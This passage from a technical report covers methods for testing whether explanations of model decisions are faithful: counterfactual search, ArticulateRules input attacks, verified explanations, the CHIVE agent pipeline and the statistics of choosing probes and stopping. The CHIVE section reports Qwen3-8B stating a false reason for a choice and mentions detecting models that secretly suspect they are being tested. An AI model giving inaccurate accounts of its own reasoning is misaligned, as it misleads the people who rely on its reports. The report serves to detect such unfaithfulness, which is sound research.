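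cost(x) = d(x, x₀) + λ|p(x) − 0.5| + β g(x − x₀) + l(x)

Here p(x) is the estimated probability of approval. The first term favours inputs close to the original, and the second favours inputs near the decision boundary, where approval and denial are equally likely. The third discourages changes to many features, and the fourth excludes inputs that look unlike the real data. The weight λ grows during the search, so reaching the boundary matters more and more.

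ACE estimates p(x) with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output at untried inputs and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. After about 30 initial queries, it repeatedly queries the input expected to improve most on the lowest objective value found so far, updating the estimate after each query.

For one patient in a diabetes dataset, ACE needed an average of 71 queries to find a change to the input that altered the model's decision. Growing Spheres, which samples at increasing distances from the input until the decision changes, needed 28,013, but the change it found was only about a sixth as large. For one applicant in a German credit dataset, ACE used 68 queries to find changes averaging 7.5 units, while another method, BayCon, used 973 and always found a change of one unit. A tester who wants to check an exact income cut-off may therefore need a method that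 uses more queries.

A reversed decision can be consistent with the explanation. If the search lowers the income and the loan model denies the applicant, that is what R0 implies. ACE can hold fixed the features that an applicant can't change, such as age. A tester could instead fix the features that the explanation cites, so that any reversal reveals a feature that the explanation omits. To find a false citation, the tester must instead search for an input where the cited feature changes but the decision doesn't.

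Guerrero and Rojas tested ACE mainly on random forests, which always give the same output for the same input. A language model's output can vary between samples, so one atypical output could make the search misplace the boundary. The tester would need to sample several outputs at important points.

Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals*, worked out how few queries a search could possibly need. Their result covers monotone models, in which improving a feature never turns an approval into a denial. The obvious method tries every single change, then every pair, and so on. With d features and a nearest reversal that needs k changes, the number of queries grows roughly as d^k. Their algorithm needs

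S^O(k) · log d

queries, where S is the model's sensitivity, meaning the largest number of features that can each reverse the decision on their own at any one input. They also prove that no algorithm can do substantially better in general.

Changing many features at once can greatly reduce the number of queries. Suppose one of 1,000 features determines the decision. Changing them one by one could take nearly 1,000 queries, but changing 500 together shows which half contains the decisive feature, and repeated halving finds it in ten. Blanc and colleagues prove that if each new query differs from an earlier one in only one feature, the search can need a number of queries proportional to the number of features, d, even in cases this simple.

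A tester can also use repeated halving to follow up the omission probe, which changes every feature the explanation doesn't cite. If the decision reverses and there are 20 uncited features, halving will find a single responsible feature in about five more probes, each with enough draws to rule out chance. If neither half reverses the decision alone, the reversal requires changes from both. Halving is less reliable when the model isn't monotone, because two changes can cancel each other out.

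### Attacks on a stated rule

Possible changes to a language model's input text include changes in spelling, layout and language. *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) introduces ArticulateRules, a dataset for studying whether models can state the rules they follow. Each rule classifies strings of five words or digits, for example by whether they contain the word "lizard". A model sees labelled examples, labels new strings and states the rule in its own words.

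The dataset includes 15 kinds of attack, which alter a string to test exactly what the model responds to. One replaces "bush" with "shrub", another misspells "receive", and a third puts a space inside "frog". Such changes can distinguish rules that agree on all ordinary inputs. For example, only a string containing "DOG" can show whether a model that looks for "dog" ignores case.

Sherburn and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it accurately describes the model's behaviour on a wide range of ordinary and altered inputs. On the three rules that each model followed best, GPT-3 stated the rule correctly 7% of the time and GPT-4 72%. The researchers then trained GPT-3 until it followed ten rules with more than 90% accuracy, even under attack, but it stated the rule correctly in none of 200 tests. After further training on correct explanations, it still scored 0% on seven of the ten rules.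 These are old models, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones, but the attacks remain useful.

A search should include many kinds of change, because one experiment shows that a model that handles some kinds can still fail on another. Sherburn and colleagues trained GPT-3 on 14 of 15 kinds of attack and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each of the three most effective attacks. The model followed all ten rules with more than 90% accuracy when the missing attack was injected instructions, six when it was inserted spaces, and only three when it was Markdown styling, which adds formatting symbols.

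No list of attacks can rule out every alternative. A model that appears to respond only to "lizard" might also respond to the invented word "zyrpluk", which the tester would never think to try. The only reason to dismiss this alternative is that it was very unlikely before any testing, so the tester can give it a tiny prior weight.

### Proving that no counterexample exists

For a small neural network with numerical inputs, software can sometimes prove that there are no inputs on which the explanation fails. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) considers explanations that consist of a set of features, such as pixels in an image. Such an explanation holds if no combination of small changes to the other pixels can alter the classification while those in the set stay the same.

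A program called a verifier checks such a claim by calculating a lower bound on the margin between the chosen class and its closest competitor, over all the allowed changes. If the bound is positive, no counterexample exists. If it isn't, the verifier splits the problem into two cases, according to whether one of the network's internal units is active, and calculates the bound again for each. The number of cases can grow exponentially, so the verifier needs a time limit. It can end with a proof, a counterexample or, if time runs out, no answer.

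Earlier methods treated a pixel as part of the explanation whenever the verifier ran out of time checking it. De Palma and colleagues' algorithm, FaVeX, can put those pixels in a separate "unknown" group and let them vary in later checks, which makes counterexamples easier to find. They tested it on a network with 230,000 internal units that classifies handwritten digits. Over three images, it proved that an average of 327 of the 784 pixels could vary together by up to 0.25 without changing the classification, found counterexamples involving 207, and left 249 unknown. This took 74 minutes per image, while the standard approach took about four hours and found no counterexamples.

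These methods might work on a small network that scores loan applications from a few dozen numbers, but they don't work on large language models, at least for questions like the ones here. Those models are far larger than this network, which has 17 million parameters, and rewording a sentence is not a small numerical change. If a search on a large language model finds no input on which the explanation fails, that is evidence for the explanation but doesn't prove it.

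### CHIVE, a search run by an AI investigator

Language models can now write the test inputs and revise their hypotheses after seeing the results. Two papers use them to test explanations of features, which are patterns of activity inside a network. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), a language model proposes what a feature detects and then writes counterexamples to try to refute the proposal. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) keeps several competing hypotheses and, for each one, writes 12 inputs that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't.

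Karvonen and colleagues apply this approach to what a model does, in a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). The randomNum case at the start of this report came from it. CHIVE has four stages:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each, it writes a yes-or-no question that another model can use to detect the behaviour in a single response. The question then stays fixed.
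3. An investigator agent, also Opus 4.6, forms hypotheses about the cause, edits the prompt to test them, and takes 30 new responses to each edited version. It runs about 10 to 15 such experiments when the results are for evaluation.
4. A judge model scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. Karvonen and colleagues average five scores and keep explanations that get at least 8 out of 10.

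In the randomNum case, the agent tested much more than the neutral names a and b.

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
| --- | --- |
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| The function alone, without the surrounding code | 93% |
| A comment explains what each parameter does | 73% |
| Names changed to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| The user asks the model to find bugs | 43% |
| Names changed to "range" and "offset" | 20% |
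| Only "max" changed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" changed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Names changed to "a" and "b" | 3% |

The second row counts against the idea that the surrounding code causes the error. The rows where only one name changes show that the error is rare unless both names suggest the ends of a range. Someone who had changed only "max" might have wrongly concluded that this word alone was responsible. Adding a comment that explains the parameters helps less than most people would predict.

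CHIVE can also catch a model giving a false reason. Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, the model chose it in all 30 responses. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the show had been a big hit. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, although the show was just as famous.

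#### From experiments to test questions

Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured results rather than the agent's explanations, many of which probably omit something or are partly wrong. They turn each investigation into up to four claims, each stating that a particular edit changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They label a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard those in between. This gap makes it less likely that chance variation will produce a wrong label. With 30 responses to each version and a true rate near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about 13 points.

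They then apply three filters. The first removes claims about vague causes and balances the numbers of true and false claims. The second has another agent recreate each edit from a description, and keeps the claim only if the result recurs. This excludes cases like a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after almost any rewording. The third removes edits that changed more than one thing. For Gemma-3-27B, the filters reduced 4,433 claims to 1,637, then 1,433, then 1,294. The surviving cases have unusually clear causes, so a predictor may score higher on them than it would on messier behaviour.

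#### Whether internal tools help

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that read a model's internal activity. An activation oracle answers questions about that activity, a natural-language autoencoder describes it in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks it down into labelled features. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original prompt and response and estimated the probability that each claim was true, with one of the tools or with none.

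None of the tools helped. Opus 4.8 gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one 81.4% of the time without them and between 80.8% and 81.2% of the time with them. GPT-5.5 also did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, falling from 79.3% to 65.4%. Results were similar on a second target model and without the filters.

The tools' output usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely how they were connected. The natural-language autoencoder's output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the claims where this was true. The output could also mislead. In one case, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc" although the user hadn't named a channel. It had copied "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. But the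 autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that Gemma had picked a celebrity.

For a behavioural explanation, a probe is better evidence than these tools because anyone who can query the target model can run the edit directly. The tools matter more when no clean edit exists, for instance when testing whether a model secretly suspected it was being tested. Even then, Karvonen and colleagues write in a post accompanying the paper that causal claims based on the tools should count only as suggestive evidence for now.

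#### Training models to predict the results

The same experiments can train a model to predict which edits will matter. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B on about 37,000 and 40,000 claims about their own behaviour. On new investigations, both came close to the accuracy of Opus 4.8. The training also carried over to planted hints, which it hadn't included. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always said that removing a user's opinion from the prompt would change its answer. Afterwards, it said so in 82% of the cases where this was true and 9% of those where it was false.

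A tester could use a model that predicts the target model's behaviour to decide which edits to run first, and this predictor wouldn't have to be the target itself. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same claims about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did.

Training models to write explanations worked less well. The explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. It is easy to search for inputs on which such explanations fail, since each prediction can be used directly as a probe.

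#### Guessing the cause from the behaviour

Finding a plausible cause may be easier than checking it. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which researchers had used a tool that examines a model's internals to find the cause of a strange behaviour, such as answering an English prompt in Russian. They described each behaviour to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5 without revealing the cause, and asked each model ten times for five hypotheses. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least six of the ten attempts.

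Four cases are too few to show that this works in general, and Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that none of these causes is very surprising in retrospect. But they expect that a frontier model can usually produce an approximately correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, a tester can quickly get a good list of rival hypotheses, and most of the work is choosing probes that distinguish between them. When the search finds a consistent failure, a language model can propose rules that would explain it, and the tester can add those rules to the list and rank the probes again.

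### Worst cases and typical cases

An explanation can be accurate on average and still fail badly on a recognisable group of inputs. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines circuits, which are small parts of a network that researchers believe carry out a particular task. One circuit is supposed to explain how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Afterwards, Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a necklace to …" with "Mary". Over a million combinations of inputs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's averaged 5.2 and reached a maximum of 14.6. Many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit respond to romantic contexts.

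A worst-case search can also support an explanation. One circuit completes phrases such as "the war lasted from the year 1732 to 17…" with a later year. Its most likely output matched the full model's even in the ten worst cases.

Inputs that the target model gets wrong are a good place to start looking for failures of the explanation. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) found that most of the circuits it tested reproduced a model's correct answers much better than its specific wrong answers. Any explanation that amounts to "the model solves the problem properly" will predict the correct answers, so only the errors can show what it leaves out.

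How much one failure matters depends on whether the explanation is meant to hold for every input. A single consistent counterexample refutes "approve if and only if income is high", but not "the model nearly always decides by income", which is a claim about how often the rule holds.

A search for failures can't measure how often explanations fail, because it selects the inputs on which they do. The number of failures found also depends on how many attempts the tester makes. Suppose each random insertion has an independent 2% chance of exposing a failure. Trying 16 insertions per input would find a failure on 28% of inputs, and trying 100 would find one on 87%, for the same explanations. Atanasova and colleagues warn that their percentages are not overall estimates of unfaithfulness, and that trying more insertions could raise them. The share of highly misleading explanations that Mayne and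 colleagues report is closer to a typical rate, because they didn't select neighbouring cases where the explanations failed.

To estimate how often the explanation fails, the tester needs a fresh random sample from the chosen range of inputs, with none of the probes that the search found. For each input, they compare the explanation's prediction with the model's usual output over several runs. If the explanation fails on at least 5% of inputs, the chance that it predicts correctly on all 59 inputs in a random sample is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. So if all 59 predictions are correct, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 5%.

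Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use the same reasoning for the size of a discrepancy. With 95% confidence, the largest discrepancy in 59 random samples is at least as high as the true 95th percentile, but it may be far above it. The sample's own 96th percentile gives a tighter upper bound but requires 1,282 samples.

The tester still needs the search because a random sample can miss rare failures. Suppose 1% of high earners write informally and the model denies 90% of those who do. The explanation then fails for about 0.9% of high earners, and a random sample of 59 would probably include none of them. If a search has found one, the tester can sample informal applications separately, measure how often the explanation fails for them, and multiply by their share of all applications. If the tester then changes the explanation to account for the failures, the tester needs another fresh sample to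 test the new version, because the old results helped to shape it.

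## What probes cost and when to stop

The price of a probe has five parts: choosing it, writing the edit, judging whether the edit changed anything else, sampling the target model and grading the responses. A tester pays for the first three once per probe and for the other two once per draw. A probe with n draws therefore costs

cost = F + n·v

where F is the fixed part and v is the price of one graded draw. If F is small, the tester can afford many different probes. If F is large, it makes more sense to take many draws of each.

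### Two sets of prices

Arcuschin and colleagues spent $5,043 testing seven models for unstated biases in hiring, lending and university admissions, or about $97 for each bias they found. Dividing each item on their bill by the number of requests gives these averages:

| Item | Model that did the work | Price per request (cents) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewriting an application | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.13 |
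| Checking for unintended changes | GPT-5.2 | 0.20 |
| One response from the target model | average of seven models | 0.15 |
| Checking whether a response cites a factor | GPT-5-mini | 0.02 |

At these prices, a probe with 30 draws costs under 6 cents, of which about 6% is fixed. OpenAI's o3 proposed all the factors to test for $1.19. The fixed share depends on the target model, though. All of Gemma 3 12B's responses cost $31, while writing the edits, which the seven models shared, cost $1,247, so someone testing only that model would have spent most of the budget on writing edits.

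Karvonen and colleagues' CHIVE pipeline is much more expensive because it uses Claude Opus 4.6 to design each experiment, write the edit and interpret the results.

| | Evaluation data | Training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Experiments per investigation | 10 to 15 | 5 to 8 |
| Draws per version of the prompt | 30 | 10 |
| Finding the behaviour | $0.20 | $0.08 |
| Running the experiments | $0.96 | $0.70 |
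| Judging the explanation | $0.75 | $0.15 |
| Total per investigation | $1.9 | $0.9 |

At $0.96 for 10 to 15 experiments, each experiment costs 6 to 10 cents. The shorter investigations cost 9 to 14 cents per experiment, probably because the agent has to read the conversation and write a report no matter how few experiments it runs. Going by the midpoints, six extra experiments add 26 cents, or about 4 cents each, so extending an investigation is cheaper than starting another.

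These figures cover only the calls to Opus. They exclude the target model's responses, which Karvonen and colleagues generated on their own servers, and apparently the grading by Claude Sonnet 4.6. At Arcuschin's average price, 30 draws would add nearly 5 cents to each experiment.

Some of this cost is avoidable. Karvonen and colleagues judged each explanation five times for the evaluation data, but they think once is probably enough, which would save 60 cents per investigation. They also found that Qwen3.5-397B could run successful investigations for less than a tenth of the price of Opus. A weaker investigator may miss good hypotheses, but it can't distort the measurements, because those come from sampling the target model.

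### Information per unit of cost

When probes differ in cost, the natural approach is to divide each one's expected information gain by its cost and run the one with the highest ratio. Chernoff (1973) recommends this in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*. In *Asymptotic Behavior of Sequential Design with Costs of Experiments*, Kawamura proved that this rule eventually gives the highest possible return on the money spent in a simple problem, where the goal is to find out which of two experiments succeeds more often and one costs more to run.

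The ratio can mislead a tester with a small budget. Suppose the loan tester has 11 cents and a pool of two probes, and gives R0, R1 and R2 weights of 50%, 25% and 25%. The first probe changes only the income, which means editing one number and costs 1 cent. The second changes the postcode and tenure together, which means rewriting and checking the employment history and costs 10 cents. Each draw costs another 0.2 cents.

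The first draw of the income probe gives 0.147 bits about the verdict for 1.2 cents, or 0.12 bits per cent. The first draw of the joint probe gives 0.531 bits for 10.2 cents, or 0.05 bits per cent. A tester with 11 cents who picks the probe with the most bits per cent will start with the income probe and then be unable to afford the joint probe. More draws of the income probe can't bring the total above 0.311 bits, because it doesn't separate R0 from R2. Spending all 11 cents on the joint probe would have paid for five draws, which give 0.96 bits.

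Part of the problem is that the ratio for a single draw includes the whole cost of writing the probe. Scoring each probe over the number of draws the tester expects to take is fairer. With five draws each, the joint probe's score rises to 0.09 bits per cent, but the income probe's is still higher, at 0.15. When one probe would use up most of the budget, the tester should therefore compare whole plans instead of choosing one probe at a time.

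### More draws or new probes

Extra draws reduce sampling noise, but slowly. If a behaviour occurs at rate p both before and after an edit, and the tester takes n draws of each version, the standard error of the difference is

√(2p(1 − p)/n)

At a rate of one half, increasing the draws from 10 to 30 reduces the standard error from 0.22 to the 0.13 given earlier, which is less than a halving, but it makes large false differences much rarer. An edit that has no effect will appear to change the rate by at least 50 percentage points in about 4% of comparisons with 10 draws, but in only about one in 7,000 with 30.

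This helps explain why Karvonen and colleagues could take 10 draws for training data but took 30 for evaluation. Training on tens of thousands of claims can work despite some wrong labels, but someone judging a single explanation has no other examples to average out a mistake.

Repeating a probe can't distinguish between two rules that predict the same output for it. For example, with the earlier weights of 50% on R0 and 10% on the catch-all, repeated approvals of the applicant with a high income, an unfavoured postcode and short tenure can't raise the weight on R0 above 91%.

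A tester with 12 draws can use four on that applicant, four on a version with only the income changed, and four on a version with only the tenure changed. If every result matches R0, R0's weight rises to 98%. Only 15 of the 125 unlisted rules agree with R0 on all three probes. When edits take little effort, splitting the draws this way is nearly always the better way to use them.

Arcuschin and colleagues took just one response to each edited application. This suits their aim of measuring how much a factor shifts decisions on average over thousands of applicants. A response for a new applicant is as informative about that average as a repeat would be, and it also covers another kind of case. A single response wouldn't suit a tester who wants to explain one particular decision.

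### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

Fixing the number of draws in advance wastes some of them when the early results are clear. Abraham Wald's sequential probability-ratio test avoids this. The tester compares two hypotheses about the approval rate, and after each draw multiplies the odds between them by

(probability of this output under the first) / (probability of this output under the second)

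For error rates of 1% in each direction, the tester stops when the odds reach 99 to 1 either way.

If a probe has a predicted approval rate of 0.9 under the explanation and 0.1 under its rival, each approval multiplies the odds in favor of the explanation by nine and each denial divides them by nine. Starting from even odds, a lead of two approvals gives odds of 81 to 1, just short of the stopping threshold, so the tester stops at a lead of three. This takes about 4 draws on average.

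If the rates are 0.9 and 0.7, an approval multiplies the odds by only 1.29. Chernoff gives an approximation for the average number of draws, which for error rates of 1% is roughly

log₂ 99 / D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, in bits per draw. Here D is 0.168 bits when the true rate is 0.9. With a small correction for the 1% of tests that end in the wrong verdict, the average is about 39 draws. A better probe can therefore save far more than any stopping rule. A fixed batch with the same error rates would need roughly 80 draws, so the sequential test halves the number, but replacing this probe with the first one cuts it by nine-tenths.

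The halving may not save money either. Arcuschin and colleagues got a 50% discount from several providers by submitting requests in bulk, and a tester who waits for each result can't do that. A sensible compromise is to submit draws in small batches and check the odds after each one.

The error rates also hold only if the predicted rates are right. If the model departs from its rule in 30% of draws instead of the expected 10%, stopping at a lead of three gives the wrong verdict about 7% of the time. If neither prediction is right, the test can take many draws. With predictions of 0.9 and 0.7 and a true rate of 0.81, it takes about 80 draws on average, and the two verdicts are about equally likely. The tester should therefore set a maximum number of draws beforehand and report "undecided" if the test reaches it.

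### Choosing and stopping together

Wald's test repeats one experiment. As *Active Hypothesis Testing for Quickest Anomaly Detection* (2014) explains, Chernoff's contribution in 1959 was to let the experimenter also choose which experiment to run at each step. For a tester with a list of rules, his procedure works like this:

1. Find the rule that best fits the results so far.
2. List the rules that would give the opposite verdict.
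3. Run the mix of probes that gives the most information against whichever of those rules is hardest to exclude.
4. Stop when the best-fitting rule is far enough ahead of all of them.

In symbols, the third step chooses the share p(x) of draws that each probe x should get, so as to

maximise the minimum over r of Σ p(x) D(P(y | x, best rule) ‖ P(y | x, r))

where r ranges over the rules with the opposite verdict. The tester then picks the next probe at random according to these shares.

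If R0 fits best in the loan example, the tester uses every draw to change the postcode and tenure together, because this gives 2.54 bits per draw against both R1 and R2. Without that probe, the tester would have to divide the draws between changing the postcode and changing the tenure. Each of those changes excludes only one rival, so the information against each rival would fall by half and the test would take about twice as long.

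Excluding unlisted rules as well takes more draws. Suppose the tester wants to exclude all 127 rules that compete with R0. For each of the seven possible probes, one of those rules differs from R0 on that probe alone, so the tester has to spread the draws evenly over all seven. By the same formula, the information against the rule that is hardest to exclude then falls to 0.36 bits per draw.

Chernoff proved that, as the penalty for each draw approaches zero, no procedure can do better than his under one hypothesis without doing much worse under another. This guarantee concerns long tests, and most audits are short. Chernoff points out that his procedure gives a best guess the same weight whether it is based on a few observations or many. In *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, Meeter, Pirie and Blot compared it with Box and Hill's method, which approximates expected information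 gain. Chernoff reports that when tests stopped at error rates of about 5%, Box and Hill's method did better on both of the paper's test problems, one of which was to find the odd coin in a group. Early on, his procedure could concentrate on uninformative experiments.

Mukherjee, Tripathy and Nowak (2020) measure this weakness in *Chernoff Sampling for Active Testing and Extension to Active Regression*. Their bound on the number of samples has one term for the early phase, when the best guess may still be wrong, and another for confirming the right answer. In an example with only two experiments and three hypotheses, the first term is about 300,000 and the second is 3.4.

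The original proof also assumes that every experiment separates every pair of hypotheses. No probe in the loan example does this, because there are only two possible decisions, so at least two of the three rules always predict the same one. *Controlled Sensing for Multihypothesis Testing* (2012) removes the assumption by occasionally picking an experiment at random. A tester who already reserves some draws for random probes gets this protection without extra probes.

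This suggests ranking probes by expected information gain at first, and switching to Chernoff's procedure once one rule is clearly ahead. Expected information gain gives little weight to unlikely rival rules, whereas Chernoff's procedure makes sure that the tester eventually excludes them too.

Under Chernoff's stopping rule, which also accounts for the cost of a mistake, the tester stops when the expected loss from a wrong verdict has fallen to about the price of another draw. If a wrong verdict costs $1,000 and a draw costs 0.2 cents, that happens when the chance of error is about two in a million. With predicted rates of 0.9 and 0.1, a lead of six is enough, which takes seven or eight draws on average. But nobody should believe the chance of error is really that low. Long before then, the main risk is that the model follows a rule the tester never listed or that an edit changed something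 else, so the money is better spent on a different probe.

### Sampling in Anchors

Chernoff's problem resembles the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler chooses which of several slot machines to play next. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates his result as a bandit problem in which each experiment is one machine. *Anchors*, by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin (2018), applies a bandit method to explanations of a model's decisions.

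An anchor is a condition that nearly guarantees the model's decision. "Income is high" is an anchor for an approval if the model still approves nearly all high earners when their other features vary at random. The anchor's *precision* is the share of these altered inputs that get the original decision. Ribeiro and colleagues look for a condition whose precision is above a chosen threshold with high confidence, and prefer conditions that apply to many inputs.

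The method starts with no conditions and adds each feature of the original input in turn to form a set of candidates. It keeps a range of plausible values for each candidate's precision. At each step it samples only two candidates, the one with the best results so far and whichever other one has the highest upper limit. It stops when the first candidate's lower limit is above the second's upper limit, or within a small tolerance of it. The best candidates then go into the next round, where the method adds a second feature.

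Suppose the loan model follows R2 and each feature varies at random with equal odds. The precision of "income is high" is 50%, because half of the high earners have short tenure. "Tenure is long" also scores 50%, and "postcode is favoured" scores 30%. The method soon stops sampling the postcode, and the tolerance means it doesn't have to separate the other two, which are tied. In the next round, "income is high and tenure is long" scores 90%, which exposes the omission in the original explanation.

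The threshold has to allow for the model's randomness. This model breaks its rule in 10% of draws, so no condition could reach a precision of 95%. An anchor is also only a sufficient condition. If the model approved everyone, "income is high" would easily meet the threshold even though income made no difference.

### Testing many factors at once

A tester who looks for omissions may check dozens of features that the explanation doesn't cite. With 20 irrelevant features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. Testing each feature at a 0.25% false-alarm rate lowers the overall chance to just under 5%.

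Correcting for multiple tests adds few draws when a probe's two predicted rates are far apart. Reducing the error rate of Wald's test from 1% to 0.05% allows for 20 tests. A probe with predicted rates of 0.9 and 0.1 then needs a lead of four instead of three, or about 5 draws instead of 4. A probe with rates of 0.9 and 0.7 needs about 65 draws instead of 39.

Arcuschin and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction in all their tests. In one, they checked 281 factors on Gemma 2 9B, so about 14 would have passed an uncorrected 5% test by chance. The model approved women 2.2 percentage points more often than men, a result that would arise only 0.3% of the time if gender made no difference. That would normally count as strong evidence, but the correction lowered the threshold to 0.018%, so they didn't report it as a bias. The effect may still be real. They accepted missing some small biases to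 be confident in the ones they reported.

Repeated checking causes the same problem as testing many factors. If a tester applies an ordinary 5% test after each of five equal batches and stops at the first positive result, the false-alarm rate is about 14%. Arcuschin and colleagues checked their results at four to six stages, starting with 200 applications and doubling the number each time. They controlled the error rate with O'Brien–Fleming thresholds, which are very strict early on and relax as the data accumulate:

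threshold at fraction t of the data = 2(1 − Φ(z/√t))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the usual cut-off, 1.96 for a single 5% test. For such a test, the threshold is 0.009% after a quarter of the data, 0.6% after half and 5% at the end, so only a very strong effect can end the test early.

They also dropped factors that were unlikely to reach significance. Once 25 pairs of applications had received different decisions, they simulated the rest of the test and dropped the factor if its chance was below 1%. Together, the two stopping rules cut the number of edited pairs by about 40% and the total cost from an estimated $7,500 to $5,000.

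A tester who uses prior weights doesn't need a separate correction for the number of rivals if the weights add up to 100%. If the tester adds 20 implausible rivals, each gets a small weight, so a single surprising result isn't enough to make any of them likely. The tester still has to report every probe, including the ones that found nothing.

### The cost of choosing

In the loan example, calculating expected information gain costs almost nothing because the predictions follow directly from each rule. When a language model has to supply the predictions, choosing a probe can cost more than running it. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) ran a version of BED-LLM that compares 15 candidate questions under 15 hypotheses at each turn, so choosing one question takes 225 predictions. If a prediction costs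 as much as a draw, the same money would pay for more than 200 draws of the best loan probe.

Most of this computation is avoidable when the list of rules doesn't change. A new result changes the rules' weights but not their predictions, so the tester can compute all the predictions once and reuse them after every draw. The tester needs new predictions only after adding a rule or a probe. Choosing probes carefully is also easier to justify when each draw takes a lot of time or compute, for example when the target model is an agent that works for an hour on each task.

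Hartmann and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to ask informative questions without calculating the expected information gain each time. The models played 20 Questions, and each question was rewarded for its expected information gain and for leading to a correct guess soon afterwards. Training more than doubled the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate, but raised the 14-billion-parameter model's by only 4.2 and 1.8 points on the two sets of targets. The trained models were 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM and beat it in two of the four comparisons.

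The skill transferred only weakly to another task. On medical cases that required questioning a patient, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6%. The larger model's accuracy barely changed, and that model became slightly more overconfident. A tester would probably have to train a model on faithfulness tests themselves, which makes sense only for someone who plans to run a great many.

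Another way to save computation is to stop evaluating weak candidates early. In *Efficient Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Expensive Computational Models*, Dinkel, Ana and colleagues (2026) first roughly estimate every candidate's expected information gain from eight sampled hypotheses. They then add eight more hypotheses at a time and drop a candidate once it has looked worse than the leader, with at least 99% confidence, three times in a row. They use the same sampled hypotheses for every candidate, so differences between candidates are less likely to come from sampling luck.

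In a test with ten candidates, the top two had nearly equal scores, 8.5 and 8.1. The method found the best one in all 1,000 runs, using about a hundredth as many model evaluations as a standard method that treated every candidate equally. In a second test, on when to take blood samples to measure a drug, the method needed less than a tenth as many evaluations as the standard one.

Dinkel and colleagues designed the method for engineering and medical simulations, not language models. It assumes that running the simulation takes a lot of computation and adding random noise afterwards takes little. This fits the loan tester's situation fairly well, because working out what a rule implies for an application written in prose may take a call to a language model, while allowing for the 10% of contrary draws takes only arithmetic. The method will save the most computation when the pool is large and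 most of its probes are poor, but too little to matter with seven probes and three rules.

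## How many inputs an audit needs in principle

A tester with a list of possible rules can work out how many draws it will take to tell them apart, but an outside auditor may have no such list and may not be able to choose the inputs. In theory, such an audit can require an infeasibly large number of inputs, but most of this difficulty disappears if the auditor can choose them.

### An explanation as a region and a simple classifier

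*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) treats the explanation of a single decision as a region of inputs that includes the original, paired with a simple classifier that should predict the model's output throughout that region. "Approved because income is high" fits this form if the region contains all high earners and the classifier always predicts approval. Anchors have the same form. Gradient-based explanations, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each feature, pair a small ball around the input with a linear classifier.

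The *local loss* of an explanation is the share of inputs in its region on which the simple classifier is wrong:

local loss = P(g(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ is in R)

R is the region, g is the simple classifier, and f is the model. If the loan model follows R2 and half of the high earners have short tenure, the local loss is 50% when we ignore the contrary draws.

*Locality*, written λ, is the smallest share of the data that falls in any explanation's region. If half of all applicants are high earners and the low earners receive the explanation "denied because income is low", λ is one half. If each explanation instead listed the applicant's exact values on 20 yes-or-no features, a typical region would cover about one applicant in a million.

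The auditor in this theory receives a random sample of inputs, with the model's output and explanation for each, and estimates what share of the explanations have a local loss above some threshold γ. Rejected loan applicants who pool the letters they got from a lender are in roughly this position, because they can compare cases but can't submit new ones.

### The bounds for random inputs

To check an explanation, the auditor needs other inputs from its region. If the region covers a share λ of the data, it takes about 1/λ random inputs to get even one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no clever way of combining the data avoids this problem in general. For any auditor, there is a model and a set of explanations on which the auditor's estimate is wrong at least a third of the time if the number of inputs is at most

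1 / (2592 · ε · λ^(1 − 8ε))

where ε is the error the auditor is willing to tolerate. For small ε, this grows roughly as 1/λ.

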